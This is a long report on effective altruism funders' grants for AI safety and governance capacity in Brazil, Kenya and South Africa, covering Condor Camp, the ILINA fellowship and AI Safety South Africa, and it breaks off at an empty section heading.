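# Effective altruism funding for AI safety and governance in low-resource countries

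## The funders, the countries and what "capacity" means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out where money and careers do the most good. It developed in Britain and the United States around 2010. Its donors first became known for buying malaria nets for poor countries, and later for paying people to study how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. Since about 2022 some of the AI money has gone to Africa, Latin America and Asia, where it pays for fellowships, research groups and meetings with officials.

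The movement's global health donors spend in poor countries because a dollar prevents more illness there. In August 2026 the largest EA funder, Coefficient Giving (2026), announced its biggest grant ever, $276 million shared with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death averted.

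Other EA donors, and often the same ones, try to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are harms on a world scale, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers cannot control. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or permanent collapse. This work has mostly stayed in rich countries, near the AI companies and the leading universities. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments to AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people to create a field where there was none. The update describes several very large grants but names no project in Africa, Latin America or the poorer parts of Asia.

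The two kinds of grant also differ in how well their results can be measured. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it picks causes by their importance, their neglect by other donors and their tractability, meaning how much extra money would help. For a cause such as lead poisoning, it can track lead levels in spices, paint or blood, but for a goal such as reducing the probability of catastrophe, it relies on intermediate goals and staff judgement. A fellowship on AI risk in Nairobi is a grant of the second kind, because nobody can count the catastrophes it averted. The evidence on such grants therefore consists largely of activities, such as training people, writing papers and holding meetings.

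### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It says its mission is to help others as much as it can with what it has. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore still provided roughly four-fifths of the money.

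Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described the aim of the funder's AI work as research and strategy that could reduce risks and improve preparedness. The funder has close ties to the effective altruism movement. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it ran a programme that paid for projects and events on effective altruism and catastrophic risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is smaller and has a more unusual procedure. It recommends grants, which are then funded by a donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, software combined the numbers, and Tallinn made the final adjustments.

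The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* treats AI as an extinction-level threat and names fairness and freedom as values crucial to humanity's survival. The fund defines a fair society as one in which morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. Country of birth is clearly one such fact. Since 2024 the fund has run a Fairness Track with its own evaluators, who look for uses of AI that would, in the fund's words, "empower the disempowered". The track is not specifically for poor countries, and in 2025 its evaluators also backed a laboratory at Cornell University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford.

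SFF has ties to effective altruism, but it does not present itself as an EA body, and its evaluators come from several camps. Tallinn "has been an effective altruist for many years", according to the introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a transcript from an effective altruism conference. In 2025 SFF recommended a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A third route is regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone else, who chooses the recipients. The usual aim is to reach projects that the donor is too large, slow or far away to notice. Manifund, for example, runs a website on which individual regranters spend such budgets and publish their reasons. SFF does something similar with its Speculation Grants, which individual grantors award ahead of the main round.

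Small pooled funds serve much the same purpose. EA Funds, which collects donations and has its own staff choose the grants, reported that its Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or an average of about $42,000 each. In 2026 it closed that fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for AI safety and governance. "Transformative" means AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

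### Countries that build no frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Low-resource countries are those whose governments and universities have little money, staff or computing power for AI. Most of these countries buy or borrow frontier models.

That leaves many decisions to foreign developers. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) points out that developers decide when to release a model, whom to build it for and what error rate to accept. It gives an example from Tanzania, where more than 95 percent of roads are partially paved dirt roads and the government wanted AI tools to help it decide which ones to repair. The existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and did poorly, so the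 government and a group of scientists had to label a new set of local images by hand and train an algorithm from scratch.

People in these countries also do some of the work behind the models. Contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review hundreds of items a day, some horrific, often with little or no counselling. Anthony and colleagues note that users in poor countries who want to complain tend to reach a regional sales office, while the staff responsible for AI policy work at headquarters.

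In its 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving worried that AI could automate the call centre and outsourced software work that some countries had counted on for growth, and shrink the taxes that pay for their health systems. It expected low- and middle-income countries to be especially exposed to the harms and badly placed to share the gains. The call comes from the organisation's global health side and explicitly leaves catastrophic risks to another fund, so these two strands of effective altruism have separate budgets even though they now fund work in the same countries.

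The argument from catastrophic risk is simpler. A global catastrophe would, by definition, affect low-resource countries too. For example, a pandemic that someone designed with the help of AI would spread across borders, and a country with few laboratories and hospital beds would be less able to respond. But this argument does not show that money spent in such a country would make the catastrophe less likely.

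The terms "Global South" and "Global Majority" both recur as names for these places. Anthony and colleagues use the first for states and institutions, and the second for people and communities with a history of exploitation, racialisation or marginalisation. The second term therefore includes many people who live in rich countries.

### What "capacity" means

A country's capacity is whatever it needs to judge and govern AI for itself. It has four parts, and a grant may add to one without changing the others.

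The most obvious part of capacity is trained people, such as a lawyer in a communications ministry who can read an AI company's safety report and spot the tests the company skipped.

Such a lawyer needs a lasting institution to work in, like a financial regulator with permanent staff who can inspect automated lending. Without these institutions, training people can lead many of them to leave the country. Anthony and colleagues describe a steady loss of talent to richer places, and report that almost 60 percent of the world's "elite" AI researchers are in the United States.

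Local evidence on harms is scarcer. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call suggests one example, a quarterly survey of pay, hours and employment in call centres and content moderation. A government with such figures could tell whether its citizens were losing work to AI, instead of guessing from American studies.

The fourth part is equipment and access to models. To test whether a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Hausa, a university group in northern Nigeria would need reliable electricity and either processors or paid access to the model.

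EA funders have used "capacity" in another sense. Open Philanthropy used "capacity-building" to mean building society's capacity to handle the risks of transformative AI. The programme covered training, events, local groups and media, all intended to bring more people into careers working on those risks. It was not primarily for research, let alone for regulators or computers. Open Philanthropy's examples included ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses around the world.

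The two senses of "capacity" can conflict. If a Kenyan graduate takes such a course and then a research job in London, the funder has met its own goal, but Kenya has lost a researcher, at least until she returns or works on Kenyan questions from abroad.

### Who sets the questions

"Consultation" needs the same care, because the word covers three arrangements in which different people decide what to ask.

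When a funder or charity asks officials and experts what they need, it chooses the questions and usually the people. An organisation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk will naturally ask about catastrophic risk, and may hear about little else. EA Funds made a related point about grants, writing that much early funding starts with a funder's idea of what should exist, and that the funder then looks for someone to build it. Open applications turn up projects that nobody had thought to request.

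Meetings before or at an international summit work differently, because the host government picks the summit's themes and the organisers of a side meeting choose a topic and guest list to fit. Guests can object to the agenda, but mostly after they arrive. Officials who attend may also be speaking only for themselves.

A country's own officials have the most control over the subject when their government invites public comment on a draft law or strategy, because the government sets the questions and a charity is one of many respondents. But a charity with foreign money can afford a longer and better-prepared submission than most local groups.

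### Why a catastrophic-risk funder might spend there

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may have four reasons to spend some of their money in low-resource countries, though all four are guesses until the cases support them. These donors could also reasonably conclude that all their spare money should go to Washington or a laboratory in Berkeley, since the main AI companies are subject to American or Chinese law.

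One reason for this funding is to find talent. Able people live everywhere, and Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. A fellowship in Brazil or Kenya might find researchers whom the established programmes miss. If it does, its former fellows should get AI safety jobs that they would not otherwise have found. It is hard to check whether the fellowship made the difference, because the strongest applicants might have found such jobs without it.

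Votes in international bodies are another possible reason. Each member of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, and African states hold 54 of the 193 seats. More than 100 countries co-sponsored the AI resolution that the United States proposed in 2024. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a well-briefed delegate may still vote as their government instructs. Useful evidence would be a position that a government changed or a passage that its delegates wrote into a text.

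A funder might also hope for national safeguards, such as a law on dangerous uses of AI, a rule for government purchases or an office that handles incidents. A country without them could become a convenient base for people whom other countries have shut out. A fairly concrete test of success is whether the safeguard exists and whether it would exist without the grant.

Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to define. People may have little trust in rules that a few rich countries write for everyone. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Participation from the Global South could make the rules better and more widely accepted. It could also make an agenda that was already fixed look respectable, which would help the funder more than the countries. The way to tell these outcomes apart is to check whether participants changed anything.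 This question is part of a wider dispute about whose priorities such programmes serve.

### The recipients

These reasons can be tested against groups that use EA funding to work on AI risks in or for low-resource countries. They include Condor Camp in Brazil, research fellowships in Kenya and South Africa, and the Centre for AI Security and Access. AI safety projects in Africa funded by Canadian and British development money offer a comparison. This report excludes bed nets and projects that only use AI as a tool for farming or medicine. It also excludes the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which SFF backed in 2025, because Singapore is rich.

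A grant does not prove that a group shares its funder's views. In the same 2025 round, SFF recommended money for two groups that would agree on fairly little: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the American right. Funding affects which groups survive and what they have time to work on, but finding out what a group believes requires reading what it has published.

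## Condor Camp in Brazil and the first projects, 2022 to 2023

Condor Camp was one of the first of these groups, and it mainly aimed to find talent. It brought Brazilian university students together for about a week to learn about existential risk, in the hope that some would make a career of reducing it. One of its founders was Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who had worked on criminal justice reform.

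The first camp took place in 2022. José, a student at the University of São Paulo, got involved in effective altruism and AI safety through it. He later started a university group, attended several more camps and began a research fellowship in AI safety theory.

The July 2023 camp was in Oxford. According to Insper, a Brazilian college with a student on the trip, 35 students first took a week-long intensive online course. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, promoted the camp. Condor Initiative, the Brazilian charity behind it, paid for travel.

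The third camp met in Mexico City in February 2024, with 17 places for Brazilians. Seven of them went to applied mathematics students at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university. FGV's *Condor Camp* describes workshops, career panels, and classes on AI governance and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The students also drafted projects to finish at home and attended a Latin American effective altruism conference.

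The early camp had covered several catastrophic risks, but Araujo wrote in 2023 that it was turning more strongly towards AI safety, which was the main theme in Mexico City. In July 2024 Condor Initiative moved further into technical training when it partnered with ML4Good (2024) on a free ten-day boot camp in Brazil. Participants were to build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

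Open Philanthropy was the main known funder. It recommended a grant of $301,197 in June 2023, the month before the Oxford camp (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2023). A second grant of $652,465 brought the total to just over $950,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2024). The 2022 camp came before both grants, so it probably had another funder.

### What the camps achieved

In *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a request for donations, Condor Camp reported that 4 percent of its alumni held AI safety positions, 23 percent had done some AI safety research and 25 percent were working on building the community. The 4 percent would be one or two people if the other camps were about as large as the one in Mexico City.

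About 70 percent of alumni answered the follow-up surveys, and those who had stayed interested were probably more likely to reply. At the latest camp, 82 percent of participants thought they were unlikely to have achieved similar outcomes without it. That is encouraging, but students can only guess what they would otherwise have done, and the camp had no comparison group of rejected applicants.

In November 2024 Condor ran the same kind of camp in South Africa, where other groups run longer research fellowships. The camp had 24 participants and cost $61,004, or about $2,500 each. Six participants founded AI safety groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch universities. A third of the participants applied for entry-level fellowships or similar programs. All of these applicants passed the initial screening, but only two reached later stages.

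Condor Camp and another well-known programme, the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have since closed. A Brazilian researcher's 2026 survey of the field, *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, gives no reason for either closure. It concludes that the region has people entering the field but lacks permanent institutions, senior researchers and funding that would survive the loss of one donor.

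### Three phases

Araujo had warned of this fragility in 2023, in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He divided the short history of AI safety field-building in low- and middle-income countries into three phases. He drew on his work in Brazil and on conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere, many of whom were building effective altruism groups rather than AI safety ones. He was fairly confident in his account of the history but less confident in the advice he based on it.

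In what he called the growth phase, up to November 2022, money was easy to get, even for experiments. One source was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. Little of its money went directly to poorer countries. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list as of July 2022, has 112 entries. They include $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $160,000 for a book on longtermist currents in historical African thought, and $200,000 for identifying gifted children in poorly served parts of India. None is for Condor Camp or any other project in Brazil.

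Some of this money may have helped Latin America indirectly. The fund gave $135,000 to EffiSciences, the French group that started ML4Good, and $95,000 to set up Apart Research, which later organised AI safety hackathons across the region.

Araujo thought the risks in this period were low. Most of these countries had no obvious role in developing advanced AI, so a clumsy talk to students did little damage. It was harder to show audiences that AI risk was relevant to them. Organisers usually presented it through longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority, but their audiences could see more urgent problems nearby. Many organisers disliked making that case, and Araujo had sometimes played down AI in favour of more familiar causes. He thought it better to explain how a catastrophe would affect ordinary concerns, as Covid had disrupted schools and health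 services.

The crisis phase began when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The exchange's charitable money disappeared, and other funders became slower and more cautious. The movement also faced scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in it. Araujo says many projects in poorer countries slowed down, froze or closed, but he gives no count.

The main risk was now to reputation. Araujo had heard that professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico were telling newcomers, including Condor participants, that AI safety was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult. He believed this put some people off. These anecdotes include no names or numbers, and the professors may have objected to the ideas themselves, not only to the scandals. During the crisis he wrote two memos urging caution, one of which argued for slowing down AI safety field-building worldwide.

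Attention returned in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made the subject easier to grasp. In Brazil, existential risk reached the national news after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke out about the dangers. Araujo called this the mainstream phase. Open Philanthropy resumed its grants, but less money was available than before FTX collapsed, and projects had to meet a higher standard. Condor Camp's grant in June 2023 fits this account.

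Projects that had covered several risks began to concentrate on AI, and new projects started. But many other groups wanted to talk to officials about AI, and Araujo feared that officials would struggle to tell which groups were serious.

### Why the funding gap did more damage in poorer countries

A grant that arrives six months late is a minor problem for an organiser with savings, but Araujo said such delays did more damage in poorer countries because organisers there more often help to pay their families' bills. Even those who were not short of money tended to feel that they had few chances to succeed and could not risk a long gap in their careers. Organisers therefore took other work, and when funding did come, some had already moved on and others did not want to return to such an unstable field.

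If he is right, paying later would not undo the harm, because the person who knew the students and had contacts at the university would already have left. The evidence is mostly his own experience, but Condor Camp later found something similar in South Africa. During the camp, the number of participants who named lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8, while the number who named funding rose from 5 to 10. They had learned more about the field, perhaps including how few paid jobs it offered.

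### The advice to start small

Araujo advised new organisers to start small, for example by teaching a few colleagues, and not to advertise it widely. He said they should ask experienced people for criticism before putting months into a plan. He noted that this can feel riskier to people outside the movement's main centres, who may not be used to showing unfinished work to strangers. They should approach senior decision-makers only once they had a track record and good feedback. He thought that starting with policy research or meetings with policymakers was usually a mistake.

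His reason was the danger of "poisoning the well", where a poor first effort spoils things for everyone who comes later. For example, if two students got a meeting with a legislator's adviser but could not explain how the rule they wanted would work, the adviser might decide that AI safety people are amateurs and listen to an industry association instead. Araujo thought this could happen quickly and be hard to reverse because so many groups were competing for attention.

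Araujo also worried about speeding up AI development, because a government that hears how powerful AI may become could decide that it needs to catch up. He compared this to environmental policy, where Brazilian presidents of both left and right have treated protection as a luxury of rich countries that already had their chance to develop. An organiser might get officials to listen by presenting safety measures as a way to close the gap with the leading countries, but this can also encourage a race. He gave the example of the British prime minister, who had used safety to help argue for faster AI development at home. One reader replied that this had become much less of a concern because AI was advancing anyway, and Araujo partly agreed. The concern seems weaker still for Brazil, which builds no frontier models.

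He listed several ways the advice could be wrong. Public interest might fade, in which case organisers should move fast and set the terms of the debate while they can. Field-building might do more harm than good by drawing people into making AI more capable, in which case organisers should stop. Poorer countries also differ so much that his generalisations might not hold outside Brazil. He had founded a training programme himself, so the advice favours the kind of work he knew best.

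### People who leave

Training can also lead people to leave the country, and sometimes to leave safety work. Araujo had recently met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, left a poorer country for a fellowship and ended up doing capabilities research at AI laboratories. For a donor who fears an AI catastrophe, that could be worse than no result. Araujo also acknowledged that the most talented students might find opportunities abroad without help.

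An emigrant's home country loses about as much whether they work on safety or on capabilities. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* names several Latin Americans who work on AI risk in northern institutions, including Clarissa Rios Rojas from Peru, at Cambridge, and Araujo, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The survey defends them, partly because they can bring the perspective of less powerful countries to places that would otherwise lack it. A reader who had studied the options for people starting careers in Chile said more bluntly that most of the strongest opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union, and that the case for local projects was generally weak.

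Condor's stated plan was to equip people from the Global South to work on AI safety, though not necessarily in their home countries. Some did work at home. Two alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do, and started a class on it at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro. Such a class can keep training Brazilians after its founders leave if someone else can teach it.

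### How the advice has held up

Later projects in Latin America provide some evidence for starting with small projects. In December 2023, organisers in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil, held what *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* calls the country's first AI alignment hackathon. Thirty students took part and produced three notable entries. The event gave the organisers practice at low cost, but it provides little evidence about what the students did next.

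Argentina offers a stronger example. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* reproduces the text of a $77,000 Open Philanthropy grant for six-month scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, where established researchers would mentor students. The scholarship is now part of the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has about 200 members, publishes research and is probably the largest such community in the region. The grant was about a twelfth of what Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp, which no longer runs. The most likely reason the Argentine program lasted and Condor Camp did not is that the Argentine students had supervisors and a university nearby for months, while Condor's students went home after a week. Two cases are too few to confirm this, and a group can survive without having much effect.

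Steady pay is still scarce. In 2026 Apart Research ran a hackathon for the Global South with 17 physical sites. AI Safety México ran two of them, in Mérida and Guadalajara, to reach people a single-city event would have missed. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were now trying to move into AI safety, though the organiser advised readers to take this figure "with a pinch of salt". *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* reports that the organiser relied on AI agents for much of the work and was looking for money to do the job full-time.

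The advice to keep away from policymakers is harder to judge. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a young Spanish-language group based in Spain, did policy work and seems to have done well. ORCG's *2024* (2024) reports that Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote a prologue for its report on catastrophic risks in Latin America, and that the group joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The prologue does not show that policy changed, but the group does not seem to have damaged its standing with policymakers. Even so, ORCG (2024) told donors that only its AI work had funding through 2025 and that other areas were short of money.

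Established institutions can reach policymakers more easily than most student groups can. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy think tank, held a closed workshop in Brasília with the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade, a Rio research institute, to discuss a national AI safety institute with people from government, business and universities. But their reputation was not enough to get the institute created, and it remains a proposal with no legal mandate or budget.

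Araujo gave no example of an official who turned away after a bad first meeting, while the downside of waiting is fairly easy to see. Brazil's main AI bill went through years of drafting and about a dozen public hearings. An organiser who spent 2023 and 2024 building a track record would have missed many of the chances to influence it. A new group could reduce both risks by working with an experienced local lawyer or institute, which would let it take part early without presenting itself as the expert.

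## Research fellowships in Kenya and South Africa

Two African programmes last for months, unlike Condor Camp's short trips, and expect participants to finish a piece of research. If training can add to a country's capacity, the effect should be visible in programmes like these. The ILINA Program, which teaches in Nairobi and online, has admitted young Africans every year since 2022. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought ten researchers to Cape Town for three months in early 2026.

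### How ILINA began

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, a Nairobi-trained legal scholar, to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The undated grant record does not name ILINA, the programme Abungu coordinates, but its description fits. The money came from the part of Open Philanthropy that aimed to enlarge the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. By comparison, Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research* records $836,507 in November 2024 for a London-based group's fellowships on similar subjects.

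Cecil Abungu's profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists a lectureship at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, a Harvard master's degree and research on traditional African thought about the long-term future. A newer profile at the Institute for Law & AI mentions work on who should be liable for harm from highly capable AI.

His programme also shifted towards AI safety, much as Condor Camp had. In its 2024 call for applicants, ILINA Program still invited projects on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. By 2025 its website described it as a platform for Africans to learn, do research and take action on AI safety.

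### The seminar, the project and the pay

ILINA's 2024 programme consisted of a seminar and a research project. The seminar ran for about twelve weeks from mid-June, in person in Nairobi or online for people elsewhere in Africa. Undergraduates could take it without doing the project. Fellows, mostly recent graduates, took the seminar and then spent at least 20 hours a week from September to November on their project, with a mentor. Applicants propose their own projects, and ILINA publishes a list of topics as a starting point.

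In 2026 the programme offered two tracks, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing that an AI system wrote for the effective altruism movement's main website. The governance track was for people with a background in the social sciences or humanities, and the technical track was for people who could program in Python.

Abungu planned the 2025 seminar himself, and his *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* has nine weeks on AI safety governance and three on research methods. It begins with what a computer is. Later classes cover how to test models, how much evidence should justify stricter rules, how governments might control chips and training data, and who should pay when an AI system causes harm. In the class on catastrophic risk, students also discuss whether people overstate the danger. That week's required readings mostly argue for worry, while readings by the best-known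 sceptics are optional.

Abungu told students that the course would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. This focus is practical, since most of the rules for frontier AI come from those two places. None of the required readings for the nine governance classes has an African country in its title, and they include several articles of the EU's AI Act but no Kenyan law.

ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 in 2024 and offered $5,000 in its 2026 listing. The project period was about a month longer in 2026, so pay for the minimum project hours, excluding the seminar, stayed at roughly $15 an hour. In 2026 ILINA also asked donors on Manifund for funding to pay each fellow $12,000, or about $35 an hour, and to cover conference travel. It wanted to match the stipends of other fellowships on existential risk from AI.

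Manifund approved the project, and Abungu asked how to send the funds to ILINA's fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. (A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a group without suitable legal status.) One supporter described the decision as a bet on the founder, whose work they knew. Regranting often relies on this kind of personal knowledge. It is quick, but it favours organisers who already know people in the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also backed ILINA in 2025.

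The case for higher pay is fairly strong. Young researchers probably face the same money pressures as Araujo's organisers, and some take other work alongside the fellowship. Amelia Midwa, for example, finished as the best overall law undergraduate at Strathmore, then combined an ILINA fellowship with an internship in tax litigation at PwC Kenya, according to JEPA Africa's *Amelia Midwa*. On $12,000, she could more easily have given the research her full attention.

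### From persuading governments to advising them

In its early research, ILINA tried to show that countries outside the AI race could affect its outcome. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) objected that nearly all work on governing catastrophic AI risk focused on the United States, China and Europe. They cited a hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy.

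Three of their four reasons were technical. Companies might train dangerous models in data centres or on supercomputers in the Global South. Developers also depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and some of the raters work in these countries. And local programmers could make a powerful, openly released model more dangerous by training it further.

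The fourth reason was diplomatic. Governments in the Global South have shaped international rules before, for example by arguing that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their growth, or that public health matters more than drug patents.

The technical reasons apply to few places. At the outset, Abungu and colleagues named India, Singapore and Brazil, none of which are in Africa. A company that disliked one country's rules could also move its data centre or rating work to another. The diplomatic reason applies to many more countries, because even a poor state can join a coalition. But these governments may resist limits on highly capable AI if they come to see it as essential to their development, which gives anyone who fears a catastrophe a motive to persuade them otherwise.

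ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* offered applicants in AI governance six topics, including how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The following year's list, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, has seven areas, and the first is African AI policymaking.

| 2025 topic | Closest 2026 topic | What changed |
|---|---|---|
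| Any idea in a general collection of AI governance questions by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI | None | ILINA replaced an open invitation with seven named areas |
| Using existing law to prevent catastrophic or existential risks | Legal doctrine; whistleblower protection; AI agents | Same interest, with narrower questions, such as what counts as "reasonable belief" when experts disagree |
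| Preventing large-scale biological attacks that use advanced AI | Evaluations of AI misuse | Fellows run tests themselves, and the subject now includes manipulation, surveillance and healthcare |
| Making Global South governments more concerned about existential risk | African AI policymaking | Fellows advise governments instead of working out how to alarm them |
| Ways for Global South governments and people to steer AI development towards safety | EU AI law and Global South AI safety | Attention moves from AI developers to a foreign law that may spread |
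| Any other strong project on preventing catastrophe | None | Dropped |
| None | Threat modelling for the Global South | New: fellows map how frontier AI could cause harm in these countries |

The biggest change is that the research could help African regulators, whatever they think of existential risk. A study of how to make governments worry about extinction is mainly useful to people who already worry about it, but a regulator could use a study of how to adapt European rules. For example, a ministry that copied the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models would need to decide who would check compliance, and it might have only two or three technical staff. ILINA also asked for primary data on the effects of AI in African countries, which their governments mostly lack.

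The programme's limits changed much less. ILINA still wanted African policy that was "aligned with AI safety objectives", so the goal was fixed before any policymaker took part. Threat modelling focuses on harms that would not occur without frontier AI, which probably leaves out an older, biased credit-scoring program. Four of the seven areas (whistleblowers, misuse, agents and legal doctrine) would suit a fellowship in Boston equally well.

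The word "existential" appears in three of the six topics for 2025 and in none of the 2026 topics. But in its Manifund request of the same year, ILINA told donors that higher stipends would help talented Africans to do "high-impact AI x risk work". Groups often describe themselves differently to applicants and funders, and both descriptions can be true. ILINA's purpose seems to have changed less than its topics, though the projects that fellows complete will be better evidence of that purpose than either list. ILINA may have changed the topics because it learned what African officials find useful, or because it found, as Araujo did in Brazil, that talk of extinction puts people off.

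### Where ILINA's people went

In 2024 ILINA said its alumni had gone on to the research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa, but it gave no numbers. Admission to the AI Futures Fellowship is weaker evidence of the alumni's quality than it looks, because Abungu was one of the fellowship's advisers. Those who got in may well have been good, but their selection was not quite an outside judgement.

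Michelle Malonza, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, took that fellowship. CSER's *Michelle Malonza* lists her as a research associate at ILINA who would spend time in Cambridge on a project about AI in critical infrastructure, with money from OpenAI. Her post at ILINA is a research job in an African organisation, which a funder of African capacity should want, though the job depends on foreign donors.

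The other co-author, Sumaya Nur Adan, has had the most prominent career. She studied law at Strathmore and the ethics of AI at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*. She was then a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and an adviser on AI risk in the British government, and she is now a research affiliate at Oxford. She also held a 2024 fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Araujo went too, according to IAPS's *Sumaya Nur Adan*.

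ILINA can take only part of the credit for Adan's career. The University of Cambridge's *Sumaya Adan* lists her as a Mastercard Foundation scholar and mentions earlier work for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. With that record, she would probably have had an international career without ILINA. She has contributed to the African Commission's work on AI and human rights, so Africa has not entirely lost her expertise, but her listed posts are in Britain or with international bodies.

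Others were still studying or had just started work. When Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA fellow, was a master's student at Harvard Law School. Another co-author, Raqda Sayidali, was an undergraduate at Strathmore and a researcher at ILINA. Midwa was in Nairobi, although her ILINA research covered American tort law.

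Adan, Midwa and Sayidali all studied at Strathmore, where Abungu has taught. This helps with selection because he can judge students over years rather than from one application form. It also suggests that ILINA, which recruits from the whole continent, may find many of its researchers among people who were already near the top of one good law school. But the people with public profiles are a poor sample. A fellow from Lusaka who now works quietly in a ministry would matter more but be much harder to find.

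The policy record so far consists of papers. Abungu co-wrote *Building Regional Capacity for AI Safety and Security in Africa* for the Brookings Institution in May 2025, according to Wiaterek's *publications*. He and Adan were also among the 25 people who wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Many of the 25 work at African universities and research institutes. ILINA's people have earned a place in the policy discussion, but these papers cannot show whether any African government has acted on their advice.

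### AI Safety South Africa

In Cape Town, too, the work grew out of effective altruism. In 2023 Effective Altruism UCT, a student society at the University of Cape Town, held a workshop on AI safety and governance. The society's *First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* describes Benjamin Sturgeon as a former machine learning engineer who was studying AI safety on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Sturgeon is now strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, which Leo Hyams founded and runs.

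The group's donation page, *AI Safety South Africa*, describes it as a capacity-building organisation that develops talent in Southern Africa for "AI risk preparedness". In August 2026 a second page, *Cape Institute for Safe AI*, used the same description, so the group has apparently changed its name. It has taught two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Hyams says he has helped at least ten people move into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation, and a fellow at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley.

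The group also does technical work. Hyams led a team of four that completed four paid tasks for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Condor Camp helped supply people for this work. It reports on Manifund that two of its South African participants (8 percent) worked on evaluations for the institute through AI Safety Cape Town, which seems to be an earlier name for Hyams's group.

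The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship was much larger. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, and when their cooperation becomes dangerous. For example, two companies' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Fellows could also study gradual disempowerment, the idea that people might lose control of their societies bit by bit as AI takes over more decisions.

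AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, set the direction and found mentors. The University of Cape Town provided an academic home, and PIBBSS, a group that runs AI safety fellowships for researchers from other disciplines, helped with operations.

### Who paid in Cape Town

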